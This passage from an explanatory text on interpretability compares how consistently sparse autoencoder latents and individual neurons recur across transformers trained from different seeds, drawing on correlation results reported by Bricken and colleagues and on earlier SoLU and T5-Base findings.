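Bricken and colleagues also checked how many latents recur in their second transformer, which was trained from a different seed. They matched each latent in the first model's dictionary to the latent in the second model's dictionary whose activity correlated most strongly with it. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The latents for DNA sequences and Hebrew script each had a match with a correlation of 0.92.

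This comparison favours latents somewhat, because each had 4,096 possible partners and each neuron only 512. Both networks also learned from the same data. Latents for single tokens would probably recur even in two random networks, so recurrence alone doesn't show that training produced a latent. Matches are stronger evidence of this for latents that respond to broader contexts and have sensible effects on the output.

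Some latents also match neurons in very different models. Researchers studying SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret, had earlier found neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals. Bricken and colleagues found latents for all three. Because the SoLU researchers hadn't used a dictionary, these properties can't come only from fitting an SAE.

### Applying the same tests to neurons

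Neurons avoid several of these problems, because nobody has to choose a dictionary width or an L0 for them.

But sparse neuron activity doesn't always come from learned features either. In T5-Base, about half of the ReLU activations were zero before training, so training can explain only the drop from about half active to 2.7%. Even that drop may not reflect structure in the data, since Li and colleagues also found sparse activity in image classifiers trained on random labels or random pixels.

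Neurons also depend on a random seed, the one that sets the network's starting weights. The median correlation of 0.46 between neurons in the two one-layer transformers suggests that much of what a neuron responds to varies from one training run to the next. This variation matters when applying the explanation of one network to another, but not when explaining a particular network, whose neurons are fixed once training ends. The latents were more consistent than the neurons across the only pair of models that Bricken and colleagues compared.
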